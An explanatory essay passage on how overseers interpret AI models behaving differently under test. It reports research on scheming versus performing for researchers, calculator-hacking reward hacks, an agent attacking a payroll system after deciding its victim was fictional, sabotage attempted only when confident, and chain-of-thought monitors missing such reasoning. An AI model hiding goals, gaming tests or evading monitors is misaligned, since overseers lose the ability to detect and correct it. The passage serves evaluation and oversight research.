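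Overseers can also face a bad lot, a set of candidate explanations that leaves out the true one. When a model behaves better while its overseers are watching, researchers often take this as a sign of scheming, which means hiding its goals so that nobody will train them away. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, propose another explanation. The model may suspect an experiment even when the prompt says otherwise, and misbehave because researchers would find that interesting. In their experiments, models told they were deployed still judged that they were in a test 15% to 55% of the time. They argue that a schemer that suspected a test should have behaved well, yet models misbehave when told they are deployed.

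This argument is inconclusive, because a schemer that thinks a test is 30% likely may take the risk. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated schemer might distrust the clues. They also ran responses from an earlier study of this behavior through gpt-oss-20b and examined its internal features. Features related to ratings were 75% more active for responses written under monitoring than for unmonitored ones, while features related to getting caught were 7% more active. But a schemer would think about ratings too, since low ratings would lead to retraining. The features also come from gpt-oss-20b, which processed the responses but didn't write them, so they may not reflect why the original model wrote them.

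Baek and colleagues say that current methods can't distinguish a model that is scheming from one that is performing for researchers. Their hypothesis that models perform is still useful, because an overseer who has never considered it will count every sign of test-dependent behavior as evidence of scheming. The right remedy also depends on which explanation is true, since closer monitoring might deter a schemer but could give a performing model more reason to perform.

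### What overseers can do

The most direct response is to make tests harder to recognize. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. Because everything before the reply is real, the model has few clues that it is being tested, and it showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in ordinary use. When the rate of some kind of misbehavior later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts.

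The method's estimates of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, however, were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which the method predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but which occurred in 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently, and better engineering could reduce those differences. The method also only covers situations that users have already put a model in, which is harder to fix. For example, there are no earlier conversations to replay for the first agent with access to a payroll database. AISI adds that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, so it could pass even a test that it believed was real.

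Järviniemi and colleagues say that reading the chain of thought was crucial to understanding the July incident. It is less reliable for detecting incidents. They report that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor that looks for malicious intent will miss an agent that has wrongly concluded that its victim is fictional. The monitor would do better to check whether the stated evidence supports the conclusion, and to be especially strict when the conclusion permits something harmful.

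Apollo and OpenAI removed every example that mentioned a test from the data for a short training run, but mentions of tests still became more common during the run. Hobbhahn worries that any remedy, such as training models to stop writing about tests, could make their awareness of tests less visible without making it less common, which would leave overseers worse off.

Internal measures could reveal suspicions that a model doesn't write down. But Heidari and colleagues found that different measures give different results, and Feng and colleagues showed that suppressing apparent awareness can change behavior for other reasons. For now, probes are more useful for choosing which tests to distrust than for certifying a model. If a probe suggests that a model treats one set of tests as real and another as artificial, the developer should give more weight to the first set.

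Overseers could also tell models the truth about their situation. But an honest user and a tester would both write "this is real", so a model that assesses evidence well should give the statement little weight. The more often testers make it falsely, the less reason a model has to believe it in an emergency. A developer could reserve one form of message for true statements and never use it in a deceptive test. That would rule out some useful tests, and models would need evidence that the developer keeps the rule.

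A model has less to work out when an instruction applies in both cases. If the payroll agent's instructions forbid it to use any password it wasn't given, it doesn't need to determine whether Example Corp exists. In AISI's replay, 16 clarifications about the facts hadn't reduced Mythos 5's attacks, but adding a section that said DO NOT ATTACK cut them from all 25 runs to 3 of 25.
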